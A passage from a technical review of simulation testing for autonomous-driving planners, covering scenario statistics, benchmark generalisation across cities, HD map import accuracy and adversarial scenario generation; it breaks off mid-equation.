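Hand-picked scenarios don't justify even the 63%. The calculation assumes every type on the list was equally likely to be drawn, but nobody has a complete list, and researchers choose scenarios they can think of and their simulator supports. Developers have usually also worked on the situations they consider typical, so their planner is likely to do better in those than in others. In the tests of Apollo's planner, one of the three scenarios combined the other two, so the three were not independent draws either.

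A scenario set can also be harder than ordinary driving. According to Shenoy and colleagues, CARLA's challenge scenarios are based on a list of pre-crash situations compiled by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Using this list helps test dangerous situations, but makes them much more frequent than they are on the road. Because the list comes from human drivers' crashes, it can also miss errors specific to automated systems, such as braking for phantom objects. The failure rate on such a set could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on the road.

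Suppose, generously, that three tested scenarios made up 90% of what a car encounters and that its failure rate in them was at most 0.6%. The test would provide no information about the other 10%, so the overall failure rate could be as high as $0.9\times0.6\%+10\%$, or about 10.5%. More runs of the same three scenarios could lower this upper bound only to 10%.

### The 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the same reasoning to work out how far autonomous cars would have to drive on real roads to prove their safety. Their benchmark, for the research organisation RAND, was the US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They treated each mile as one trial, with a probability $R=1-1.09\times10^{-8}$ of passing without a death. For a confidence level $C$ of 95%, the number of miles without a death has to be at least

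$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx275\text{ million}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred during that driving, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

These miles show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. If the cars' true fatality rate were 20% lower than the human rate, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. If it were 5% lower, it would take 215 billion. Li and colleagues cite this figure as the distance needed to validate an autonomous vehicle, but it applies only to a difference that small. Showing that the cars are probably no worse than humans on less severe events takes much less driving, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6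 million without a reported crash.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that road testing alone can't establish whether autonomous cars are safe before they go on sale. They name simulation and scenario tests among the methods that could supplement it, but warn that uncertainty will remain. Simulated miles can't simply replace the missing road miles, even though computing power is no longer the obstacle. At the speed reported for Waymax, and assuming an average of 25 mph, one machine could simulate 275 million miles in about five months, but only by running the same 44,000 eight-second scenarios more than 110,000 times each.

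Even with endlessly varied scenarios, simulated miles would be as informative as real ones only if the simulator reproduced every kind of fatal crash at its real frequency. If it reproduces only a fraction $r$ of fatal crashes, $n$ simulated miles without a death put an upper bound of about $3/(rn)$ on the real death rate. With $r=0.1$, 275 million such miles would be compatible with up to 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Researchers can't determine $r$ from the simulator alone.

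### Scores in unfamiliar cities

A benchmark's test scenarios usually come from the same towns as its training data. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how five nuPlan planners perform when the city changes. They took drone recordings from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco, converted the maps and traffic to nuPlan's format, and chose a recorded vehicle for the planner to control. This gave 1,182 scenarios of 15 seconds each, with many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's own. The planners received no further training.

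| Planner | Familiar cities (Val14), replayed traffic | New cities, replayed traffic | New cities, reactive traffic | New cities: no at-fault collision | New cities: progress relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 89% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 89% | 50% |
| PLUTO (imitation plus rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.0 | 89% | 39% |
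| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.4 | 79% | 49% |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 86% | 36% |
| Recorded human driver | 96.4 | 90.7 | 71.6 | 100% | 99% |

The last two columns are for replayed traffic. In the familiar cities, four of the planners scored within four points of one another. In the new cities, CaRL led the next-best planner by more than 24 points with replayed traffic. PDM-Closed and PLUTO were nearly tied in the familiar cities but 11 points apart in the new ones, and their order reversed with reactive traffic.

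A car could score low without crashing often. PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions as often as CaRL did. But in a third of the scenarios it covered less than 20% of the distance that the human driver had covered, so on a real street it would have blocked traffic more often than it endangered anyone.

Strict scoring probably didn't exaggerate the drop, because the team relaxed several limits for the new cities. For example, a car could stray 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3. Under nuPlan's normal limits, the recorded human drivers would have scored only about 65. The cause of the drop is less clear, because street layout, pedestrian density, local driving habits and the map conversion all changed at once. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL benefited from practising recovery during training. This is plausible, but CaRL was the only planner of its kind in the test.

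The averages also depend on how many scenarios each city contributed. Sindelfingen supplied 490 of the 1,182, and PLUTO scored just 11.9 there with replayed traffic, so Diffusion Planner comes out slightly ahead overall. If each city had equal weight, PLUTO would lead by 47 to 33. The scenarios also come from just five places, with overlapping time windows and sometimes several test vehicles in the same window. They are therefore much weaker evidence about how a planner would perform in another city than 1,182 independent scenarios would be.

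In a second experiment, the team kept the familiar cities but disturbed the car's acceleration and steering. At the strongest setting with replayed traffic, noise that changed randomly at every step reduced Diffusion Planner's score from 89.9 to 63.4. Noise that persisted for about half a second reduced it to 52.9, even though its formula implies that it was only about half as large on average. CaRL stayed above 87 in both cases. A score on undisturbed runs therefore depends partly on the car staying within states covered by the planner's training.

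### Changing one thing at a time

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) avoided changing several things at once by building 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other an unfamiliar variation, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.

| Driving system | Success on standard routes | Success on changed routes |
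|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (receives true object positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% |

On average, the success rate fell by 22.8% of its original value. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true state succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so they were solvable, although the team had extended the driver's rules specifically for these scenarios.

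The pairs also show what the systems had learned. PlanT 2.0 steered around construction sites until the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. Its score, which combines driving score and success rate, then fell from 100 to 0. The planner had the sign's exact position, so better perception would not have helped. It had apparently learned to react to cones rather than to a blocked lane. In other tests, unfamiliar appearance did little harm. Three of the four strongest systems still stopped correctly at stop signs with stickers or snow on them.

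Gerstenecker and colleagues chose the variations to expose weaknesses, and some, such as a wall with a photograph of a road printed on it, are very unlikely. The 22.8% is therefore not a forecast for real roads, and they limit their claims to simulation.

Nguyen and colleagues compared two versions of TransFuser v6 that differed only in their training data. The version trained on data from every town scored 14.65 on the Town13 routes, while the version trained without Town13 scored 4.04. The routes were equally long and difficult in both cases, so the difference comes from familiarity with the town. Training on more maps is one possible remedy. Deliberately searching for rare failures addresses a different weakness, which is that the test set may not contain them.

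### Where a small set is enough

A small fixed set works well for regression testing, in which engineers rerun the same scenarios after every software change. If the car passed a merge yesterday and fails it today, the software change is the likely cause. For this purpose, it doesn't matter how often such merges occur on the road. A new random sample every day would work less well, because a different result could come from a different scenario. The simulator version has to stay fixed too.

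Small sets also help with diagnosis. Gerstenecker and colleagues kept their routes to an average of 219 metres so that they could attribute each failure to a single scenario. On a 12-kilometre route, a crash may result from an error several junctions earlier. One reproducible failure can also disprove the claim that a system always handles a situation in the simulator, which no number of successful runs can prove.

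Running two systems on the same routes can reveal a difference that separate samples would hide. Suppose system A passes 190 of 220 routes and system B passes 180. If each drove its own random routes, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 19% of the time. But suppose they drove the same routes, and only A passed 12 of them and only B passed 2. Both systems had the same result on the other 206, so those routes don't help distinguish them. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would arise by chance only 1.3% of the time.

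Scores on identical routes are not comparable if the scoring rules differ. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that the same network, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 on Bench2Drive under CARLA's rules, which penalise slow driving, and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own rules, which count speed separately and allow more time. A shared metric can also measure the wrong thing. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight systems, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97, and a corrected version reduced this to 0.06.

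A fixed set becomes less useful as a test when developers tune their systems to it. If a group tries 20 versions that each have a true success rate of 80%, and their results on 220 routes vary independently, the best version will score about 85% by luck alone. CARLA limits teams to 20 leaderboard submissions a month, and Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its scenarios. A group with only a few scenarios can take a similar precaution by setting one type aside and running it once, after development ends.

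## Importing high-definition maps

A planner that does well in familiar towns can fail in new ones, so researchers often replace invented roads with real ones. For this they need a *high-definition (HD) map*, a lane-level road map accurate to centimetres or decimetres. A navigation app can work with a single line for each street, but an HD map also stores each lane's edges, the lanes it leads into, and the signs and signals that apply to it.

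### Three map formats

Many simulators read OpenDRIVE, an XML format from the standards organisation ASAM. Every OpenDRIVE road has a reference line made of straight lines, arcs, spirals and cubic curves. A point on the road has two coordinates, the distance $s$ along this line and the sideways distance $t$ from it, so a function such as $t(s)=a+bs+cs^2+ds^3$ can describe a lane edge. In a junction, a separate connecting road represents each way to get from one road to another. OpenDRIVE also links individual lanes, which lets the simulator determine where traffic can go.

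Poggenhans, Pauls and colleagues (2018) designed the Lanelet2 map format for the driving software itself, and Autoware uses it. The format divides lanes into short pieces called lanelets, each with a left and a right boundary made of points. "Regulatory elements" connect a traffic light, speed limit or right-of-way rule to the lanelets it governs.

OpenStreetMap (OSM) is a general-purpose map that volunteers maintain. It usually stores a road as a line with tags, which do not always include the number of lanes. Lanelet2 uses OSM's file format, but its *Package Summary* warns that this does not mean the software can deal with OSM maps.

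| | OpenDRIVE | Lanelet2 | OpenStreetMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic element | Reference line with lanes attached | Lanelet with two boundaries | Line along the road |
| Shape | Mathematical curves | Points | Points |
| Lanes | Offsets from the reference line | Drawn individually | Usually a number, if anything |
| Junctions | One connecting road per route | Lanelets that join end to end | Roads that share a point |
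| Rules | Signals placed along the road | Linked to the lanelets they govern | Tags |

Converting a map from one format to another can change the shape of its roads. If software replaces a curve of radius $R$ with points a distance $d$ apart, the straight line between two points misses the curve by up to about $d^2/(8R)$. With points 5 metres apart, the maximum error is about 3 millimetres on a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, but 31 centimetres on a 10-metre turn at a junction. Conversion can also delete information. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a conversion from OpenDRIVE to Apollo's format that begins by removing every element Apollo cannot read.

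### An import, step by step

The first step is to find the lanes. Some datasets already contain them, and MetaDrive builds its lanes from the centre points in Waymo's recordings. Otherwise, software has to extract them from sensor data. *Divide and Conquer* (Eisemann and Maucher, 2024) does this for German motorways, using a single lidar on the front of a Porsche. Road paint reflects more light than asphalt, so the software keeps the points with a reflectivity of at least 25%, groups them into markings, and searches along each marking for the next. If it finds no line, it lowers the threshold and tries again.

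The software then uses the number of lanes in OSM to identify which lanes the lidar has found. If OSM lists three lanes and the lidar found two dashed lines, these must be the edges of the middle lane. A wrong lane count in OSM could therefore shift the road sideways by a whole lane, even if the lidar measured every marking correctly.

The next step puts all the measurements into one coordinate system. The lidar measures positions relative to the car, so the software rotates each point by the car's heading $\theta$ and adds the car's position $(x_0,y_0)$:

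$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{map}\\y_{map}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_{car}\\y_{car}\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}x_0\\y_0\end{pmatrix}$$

An error in the heading therefore shifts distant markings sideways, and small errors add up over a drive. In *An Old Dog with New Tricks*, Korzelius, Vadranapu and colleagues (2025) mapped a test track for the University at Buffalo's automated 2017 Lincoln. They first drove figures of eight to calibrate the lidar against the positioning system, but they still needed software to correct for drift. Without it, the end of a lap may not line up with the start.

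Imported maps can also get the connections between lanes wrong. In *Automated Digital Twin Construction for Highway Scenarios Using LiDAR Point Clouds*, Zhao, Bi and colleagues (2026) scanned the main carriageway of several highways and took the ramps, which their car had not driven on, from OSM. Their program works out how many lanes a ramp has from the change in the highway's lane count. Where OSM gives no count, the program assumes three lanes for a motorway. If a two-lane ramp widens a motorway from two lanes to four but OSM lacks the second count, the program calculates a change from two to three and draws a one-lane ramp.

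City junctions are harder still, since they have many more possible routes. *OpenTwinMap* (2025), a tool that converts OSM data to OpenDRIVE, does not yet fully support them. Its developers say OSM's lane and junction data is often incomplete or ambiguous.

Signals and rules often require manual work. Korzelius and colleagues drew the lanes by hand over the lidar points and added details such as speed limits in the same editor. A missing stop sign is harder to notice than a missing lane. Simulated cars can't get through where a lane is missing, but a car that drives straight across a junction with a missing stop sign appears to have passed the test.

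The simulator also needs a 3D surface. Zhao and colleagues took the median height of the measured points near each position on the reference line, which limits the influence of stray points, and fitted a smooth curve through the results. The Buffalo team turned its lidar points into a mesh of the whole track. Only the simulated lidar detects this mesh, while the cameras show separate scenery, mostly from Google Earth, so the same kerb or wall may appear in slightly different positions in the lidar and camera data.

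Once the map is imported, recorded traffic can be placed on it. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres of space on each side, so a sideways offset of a metre between the map and the recorded positions puts it partly in the next lane. Eisemann and Maucher therefore recommend creating the map and the traffic data together, so that a half-metre error in the satellite position shifts the lanes and vehicles by the same amount.

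Recordings also have gaps. *ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents a platform that converts several driving datasets into a common format for MetaDrive. The simulator removes an object at any time step where the data has no valid position for it. If the recording car lost track of a vehicle behind a lorry, the simulated vehicle can therefore vanish, and the tested car could drive through the place where it should be.

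The last step is to check the result. ScenarioNet automatically checks that a file contains the required fields and that the simulator can load it, but a file can pass even if its lanes don't join up or match the street. Eisemann and Maucher's software also checks the geometry and flags neighbouring road segments that are too far out of line. The Buffalo team found some faults, such as missing or altered roads, only after importing its map into CARLA. The import sometimes took several attempts, and each new import erased whatever the team had added in CARLA.

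### MetaDrive's test of real roads

In three experiments published in 2021 and 2022, MetaDrive's developers tested whether real roads improve training. They trained agents with two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, and tested the agents on 100 Waymo cases held out of training.

| Training cases | Algorithm | What changed | Success on the 100 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | SAC | Number of cases, up to 1,000 | Rose with more cases |
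| Generated | PPO | Number of generated maps | Did not improve |
| 100 cases, real and generated | SAC | Share of real cases: 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100% | Rose with the share of real cases |

The experiment with mixed training cases is the most informative because the total number of cases stayed at 100, so the improvement must come from what the real cases contained and not from a larger training set. Success during training fell as the share of real cases rose, which suggests that the real cases were also harder.

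The real cases had different traffic as well as different maps, so the result can't be credited to the maps alone. On generated roads, the other vehicles followed IDM-type rules and reacted to the agent, while on the Waymo roads they replayed their recorded movements. If an agent was trained only on generated roads, its training had therefore included no vehicles that wouldn't brake for it. In the Waymax experiments, training with reactive instead of replayed traffic nearly tripled the collision rate in replayed traffic. The same effect could explain part or even most of MetaDrive's result.

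The two explanations would be fairly easy to separate, because MetaDrive can also run IDM traffic on imported maps. If agents trained that way did as well on the Waymo cases as those trained with replayed traffic, the roads would be the explanation.

Li and colleagues call the difference between generated and Waymo cases a sim-to-real gap. However, their experiments measure only how well training on one set of simulated cases carries over to another simulated set, whose roads and traffic come from recordings. The results support making training cases similar to test cases, but they can't show that an agent trained on imported maps would drive a real car any better.

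The test set was also cleaner than ordinary recordings. People had selected its cases carefully, while the training cases came from the raw data and included some invalid ones. The developers suggest this is why agents trained on more than 100 real cases did slightly better in the test than in training. With only 100 test cases, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Training each agent five times with different random seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the test cases stayed the same.

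### ScenarioNet's larger experiment

In 2023, several of the same researchers ran a much larger comparison with ScenarioNet. They trained PPO agents on 40,000 generated scenarios, on 40,000 recorded ones from nuPlan's Boston data, or on 20,000 of each, and tested them all in 5,000 other Boston scenarios. As in MetaDrive's experiments, agents trained on the recordings succeeded more often than those trained on generated scenarios, but agents trained on the mixture did best.

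Li and colleagues attribute this to road shape. Almost every generated scenario has a bend, compared with about 20% of the recorded ones, so agents trained on the mixture had more practice at steering and left the road least often.

In MetaDrive's experiment, by contrast, more real cases were always better. The size of the training sets may explain the difference. When an agent has only 100 training cases, replacing 30 real ones with generated ones removes much of what it can learn about real traffic. When it already has 20,000 real cases, another 20,000 from the same city may teach it less than 20,000 bends would. If so, generated roads are more useful as a supplement than MetaDrive's results suggest.

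The agents trained only on generated scenarios failed mainly because they ran out of time. They had not learned to drive fast, and they tended to wait until other vehicles were far away. The generated scenarios had 15 vehicles per 100 metres of road, which is dense traffic unless the road has many lanes. The agents' caution may therefore come from the traffic density rather than the road shapes. If so, generating lighter traffic would be an easier remedy than importing maps.

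ScenarioNet's comparison is also a weak test of HD maps because the agents hardly needed a map. At every step they received ten points, spaced two metres apart, along the recorded human driver's path. They failed if they strayed more than 2.5 metres from this path, but they could cross solid lines without a penalty. An agent could succeed by following the points and avoiding other vehicles, without choosing a lane. As in MetaDrive's experiments, the agents sensed those vehicles through simulated distance readings, and much of the traffic was replayed.

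Even recordings from different cities differ noticeably. ScenarioNet used a neural network to compare scenarios and found that Waymo's and nuPlan's were much closer to each other than to the generated ones. Waymo's still had more complex junctions and more vehicles than nuPlan's. An imported map is therefore evidence about the place it came from. nuPlan's planners performed poorly in German cities, which shows how little may carry over to other places.

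### How accurate current tools are

Researchers can also get more realistic roads by generating them. *RoadWeaver* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) creates new roads that resemble those of real cities. It uses a neural network trained on about 58,000 pieces of OSM's road network, each covering roughly two by two kilometres, from 144 cities. The neural network produces the main roads, a set of rules adds side streets, and another program converts the result into lanes. Generating a complete map takes 1.4 to 3.5 seconds.

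| Tool | Source of the roads | Reported error | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and Maucher | Lidar, with road information from OSM | 0.34 m | A separately made HD map |
| Eisemann and Maucher | Same | 0.27 m | The tool's own map from another drive |
| Zhao and colleagues | Lidar for main roads, OSM for ramps | 0.74 m | The lidar data that produced the map |
| RoadWeaver | Generated | 0.24 m | Lane ends within the same map that should meet |

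RoadWeaver has the smallest error in the table, with an average of 0.24 metres between the ends of lanes that should connect. MetaDrive's generator averages 8.17 metres, so RoadWeaver should give simulated cars fewer broken lanes to deal with. The error does not measure how closely RoadWeaver's roads resemble any real road.

The other RoadWeaver results also concern whether the maps work. All 100 maps in a trial loaded into a simulator, and a route planner found a path for 98.7% of 1,000 trips. Dead ends made up 10.7% of the points in the road networks, compared with 43.0% for MetaDrive's generator. A low share of dead ends isn't necessarily realistic, though, because real suburbs have plenty of cul-de-sacs. OSM seldom describes lanes in detail, so RoadWeaver can learn a city's layout from it but not the exact shape of the lanes at a junction.

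The trial did not include a driving system, so it is still unclear whether these maps make better training material. Researchers could test this by repeating MetaDrive's experiment with RoadWeaver maps, training agents on more and more of them to see whether the agents' success on real roads rises.

Zhao and colleagues' error of 0.74 metres is an average over six highway recordings, with errors ranging from 0.36 to 1.12 metres. These are root-mean-square errors, which give large errors extra weight. The error was larger for lane boundaries (0.88 metres) than for road edges (0.60 metres). The lidar is accurate to 3 centimetres, so most of the error probably arose when the program sorted the points into lines and fitted curves to them.

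The true error could be larger. The comparison uses data from the same drive, so a wrong satellite position would shift the map and the reference points together and leave the result unchanged. The figure also excludes the ramps, for which the team had no lidar data. OSM may be much less accurate on the ramps, where vehicles merge.

Eisemann and Maucher's comparison with a separately made map is the most convincing of the four. It covers 44.8 kilometres of driving, but all of it comes from four drives over the same part of one motorway. Their tool also processed a larger collection of 286 kilometres and converted 91.6% of it, leaving about 24 kilometres unmapped. Most of the failures occurred where the road had no lane markings or the lidar had scanned them badly. A test set made only from the successful conversions would therefore leave out roads where a real car may have trouble for the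 same reason.

Some benchmarks require more accuracy than these tools provide. Under nuPlan's normal rules, a car may go no more than 0.3 metres outside the drivable area. If an imported road edge is 0.74 metres out of place, a car can be failed while staying on the real road or passed after leaving it. Map errors may partly explain why Canevaro and colleagues had to relax this limit for their converted drone recordings.

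The Buffalo team reports no accuracy figure for its map but did check whether the car could use it. A person drove one lap of the track, Autoware drove another, and satellite positioning accurate to 3 centimetres recorded both. The two paths were nearly the same. One lap each is little evidence, but this is the only map test in this section that used a real car.

### What a map leaves open

Even a flawless import changes only part of the testbed. It doesn't correct the sensor models, so a simulated lidar that never misses a black car will also detect every black car on an imported street. ASAM limits OpenDRIVE to the static road network and objects beside it, so weather and moving traffic must be added separately. A map contains the exact position of every lane line even in heavy snow, but a real car would still have to find its own position on that map. A simulator that supplies the position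 removes this difficulty.

A map contains traffic rules but not how closely drivers follow them. During the Buffalo test, Autoware obeyed the speed limits in its map, while the human driver went faster. Simulated traffic that obeys every mapped limit may therefore move more slowly than traffic on the real street. Recorded traffic avoids this problem but can't react to the tested car. Traffic that is both realistic and reactive requires a model of driver behaviour, which a map doesn't contain.

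An imported map may not show changes made by roadworks. In the ScenarioNet data, every Boston scenario contains traffic cones or barriers, while the Waymo scenarios contain none. Waymo's cars must have passed some roadworks in more than 500 hours of driving, so the imported data probably leaves out some cones and barriers that were there. In Boston, the recorded driver sometimes left the mapped drivable area to get around them, where a planner confined to that area would have had to stop or hit them. ScenarioNet therefore stopped treating the edge of the area as a limit.

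### When the car and the simulator share a map

In many tests, the simulator builds the road from a map and then gives the planner the same map. *LGSVL Simulator* (Rong, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator from LG that lets users edit a map and export it for the driving software, so that the two maps always match. This helps users find faults in a planner, because a mismatch between the maps could otherwise look like bad planning.

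When the simulator and the car share a map, the car's map always matches the simulated road, even if the map is wrong about the real one. If an import puts a lane half a metre too far to the left, the simulated lane is there too, and the car drives down the middle of it. The test is still fair, but it takes place on a slightly different road from the real one. A real car using the same map with an accurate satellite position would drive half a metre off centre. A shared map therefore hides map errors in the same way that a ground-truth object list hides perception errors.

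Buffalo's simulator has a similar weakness in localisation. Autoware locates the car by comparing its lidar scan with stored lidar points of the track. The simulated lidar scans a mesh that the team made from those same points, so the match should be almost ideal. On the real track, the match can be worse because hedges grow and parked cars come and go after the mapping drive.

How much a map's errors would affect a real car depends partly on how the car uses the map. If the whole map is 30 centimetres too far east, a car that finds its position by matching its lidar to that map will also place itself 30 centimetres too far east, and the two errors cancel out. Distortions within the map do not cancel. Eisemann and Maucher found that maps of one road, made by the same tool within eight weeks, typically differed by 0.27 metres. This gives a rough idea of the total error, including the part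 that would cancel out.

Age can cause much larger errors, because a closed lane or a new junction layout makes a map wrong by metres. *FlexMap Fusion* (2024) names keeping maps up to date as one of the main challenges of making them. *Automatic Odometry-Less OpenDRIVE Generation From Sparse Point Clouds* (Eisemann and Maucher, 2023) says that simulation roads taken from existing maps or aerial images are often out of date, especially at roadworks, and that a road can even change between the drive that records its shape and the drive that records its traffic. These are mapmakers' judgements, and we can't tell from them how often an old map leads to a driving error.

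Researchers could use a simulator to test how much a planner depends on a perfect map. They would build the road from one map, give the planner a second version with deliberate faults, and compare the results with those from the perfect map. They could shift lane edges by about 0.3 metres, remove a stop sign, or show a lane as open when it is closed on the simulated road. To detect the larger faults, the planner would also need a source of information that contradicts the map, such as a camera image or a list of traffic cones.

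## Generating more varied and more dangerous scenarios

An imported street has no traffic until researchers add it, and most real traffic is uneventful. They can create more varied and more dangerous scenarios by changing an existing scenario at random, importing recorded traffic, reconstructing crashes from reports, or searching automatically for traffic that makes the planner fail.

### Four ways to enlarge a scenario set

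Varying scenarios at random takes the least effort. *Bridging Simulation and Usability* (Abouelazm, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) presents a CARLA tool that needs no programming. The user marks a region of a map, and the tool can pick the road users, their behaviour and the weather at random. Most of the resulting scenarios will be harmless. If one combination in 10,000 is dangerous, 10,000 runs still have a 37% chance of missing it.

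Recorded traffic is realistic but contains just as few dangerous situations, so researchers select cases from it. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose cases from a very large study of everyday driving. The selection must represent ordinary driving and include high-risk cases. These aims conflict because including even one near-crash in a set of 100 makes near-crashes 1% of the set, however rare they are on the road.

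Engineers can work backwards from the damage and skid marks described in a crash report. A 20-metre skid with a deceleration of 7 m/s², for example, implies a speed of at least 60 km/h. Engineers have to guess whatever the report leaves out and try several versions, as Volvo did with its 20 variations of the Tempe crash. Some generators also work backwards from a collision, but without using a particular crash. *KG-ASG* (2026) describes a program that takes a recorded scene, identifies the type of collision that could happen there, and generates the movements that lead to it.

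| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Cheap and unlimited | Few dangerous cases; invented frequencies |
| Recorded traffic | Real behaviour | Few dangerous cases; other road users may not react |
| Crash reports | Situations that have led to crashes | Missing details; mostly human drivers' errors |
| Search | Many failures for little computing time | Failures may be implausible or unavoidable |

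### One cut-in, three kinds of traffic

Whatever the source of a scenario, the simulator needs a rule for how other road users move once the tested car does something new. Suppose a recording shows a human driver at 25 m/s letting a van pass in the next lane at 30 m/s. In the simulation, the tested planner instead moves into the van's lane, 20 metres ahead of it. Even after a second's delay, a real van driver could avoid a collision by braking very gently, at about 0.8 m/s². With log replay, the van repeats its recorded motion, so it continues at 30 m/s and hits the car four seconds later, and the simulator records a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided.

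Under the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the van reacts by braking. When the gap $s$ is much shorter than the desired gap $s^*$, the braking term, $a_{\max}(s^*/s)^2$, is much larger than the model's other terms. With a standstill distance of 2 metres, a headway of 1.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s², the desired gap is 108 metres. The actual gap is only 20 metres, so the van brakes at 29 m/s², roughly three times what tyres can deliver on a dry road. The model has no upper limit on braking, so the simulator has to impose one.

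This instant, hard braking can hide a danger. Suppose the planner, driving at 20 m/s, cuts in only 8 metres ahead of the van. Without braking, the van would close the gap in 0.8 seconds, before a driver with a one-second reaction time could touch the brake. The IDM van brakes as soon as the car counts as being in its lane. With a braking limit of 7 m/s², it matches the car's speed after closing 7.1 of the 8 metres. The planner passes the test, which gives the engineers false confidence in a manoeuvre that is safe only if the driver behind reacts faster than a human can.

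In *DriveZero*, the recorded human drive scores 93.5 on nuPlan's Val14 scenarios when the other vehicles are replayed, but 80.3 when IDM controls them. The human's path is identical in both tests, so the lost points come from the traffic. Replay can also make a vehicle that enters partway through a recording appear on top of a car that has left its recorded path. During training, the Xiaomi team adds such a vehicle only if the tested car's position and heading are within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of the recorded ones, and nothing is in the way.

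Learned agents replace the rule with a neural network, often one trained on recorded traffic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a model of one roundabout in which vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with a real rate of 1.21. The model also reproduced the mix of crash types and severities in five years of police reports. Matching crash statistics is a much stricter check than whether the traffic looks natural, but the result covers only one roundabout. The simulated drivers also all behaved like humans, and a planner that drives differently can create situations absent from the network's training data.

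### AdvSim, a search from 2021

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, searched for failures of complete driving systems, from lidar data to planned path. Most earlier searches had given the planner the true positions of other vehicles. The team, from Uber's self-driving unit and two Canadian universities, used the following procedure:

1. Take a six-second scene from a recorded drive and pick a vehicle to alter, such as the closest one that could reach the tested car.
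2. Generate possible paths for this vehicle with the bicycle model. Discard any that would hit another road user or the tested car on the path its human driver took.
3. Let a search algorithm propose changes to the vehicle's starting state, acceleration and steering, and replace the result with the nearest permitted path.
4. Update the lidar data with LiDARsim. This means deleting the vehicle's old points, filling the hole with background, inserting the vehicle in its new position and removing the points now hidden behind it.
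5. Give the driving system one second of this data and let it plan the next five seconds.
6. Score the plan by $\mathcal L=\ell_{IL}+\sum_t \ell^{t}_{col}$, where $\ell_{IL}$ grows with the distance from the human's path and $\ell_{col}$ with collisions.
7. Use the scores so far to choose the next proposal, and keep the scene with the highest score.

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the score and tries the most promising changes. It found more collisions with 75 trials per scene than a genetic algorithm did with 1,600 trials. The table shows how often each system planned a path that would lead to a collision within five seconds.

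| Driving system | Original scenes | Scenes altered to defeat this system | Scenes altered to defeat NMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL (imitates human drivers) | 20.4% | 25.2% | 24.9% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% | 14.5% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% | 14.0% |

The average collision rate rose from 13.9% to 32.8%. Wang and colleagues describe this as an increase of over 200%, but the increase calculated from their figures is 136%.

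The last column shows that a search finds the weak spots of one system. The scenes that defeated NMP were barely harder for PLT than the originals, so ranking the two on those scenes would be unfair to NMP. Engineers who change their software need to search again, since fewer failures on the old scenes may only mean that the software now fails on different ones.

Wang and colleagues also retrained P3 with altered scenes, and its collision rate on altered scenes fell from 32.0% to 17.7%. But extra training on difficult real scenes alone reduced the rate to 21.1%, which is about three quarters of that improvement. All these tests were open loop.

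*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that training on generated scenes cut closed-loop collision rates from 28.0% to 12.2% for the planner SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another planner, DiffusionDrive. Open-loop scores did not predict these gains. On DiffusionDrive, three rival methods did better on open-loop collisions.

### Implausible and unavoidable crashes

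The main objection to search is that a program rewarded for collisions will find crashes that are impossible or unavoidable. If a lorry swerves across three lanes at the last moment, the crash reveals no fault that engineers could fix. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) shows examples of two earlier methods, CAT and SEAL, sending vehicles off the map.

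To keep its scenarios plausible, *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network trained on Waymo's recordings to estimate how likely a driver is to choose each of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. The search considers only the 20 most likely combinations and normally picks the one that brings the attacking vehicle closest to the tested car.

To keep the crash avoidable, they train another network to estimate

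$$V^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t)$$

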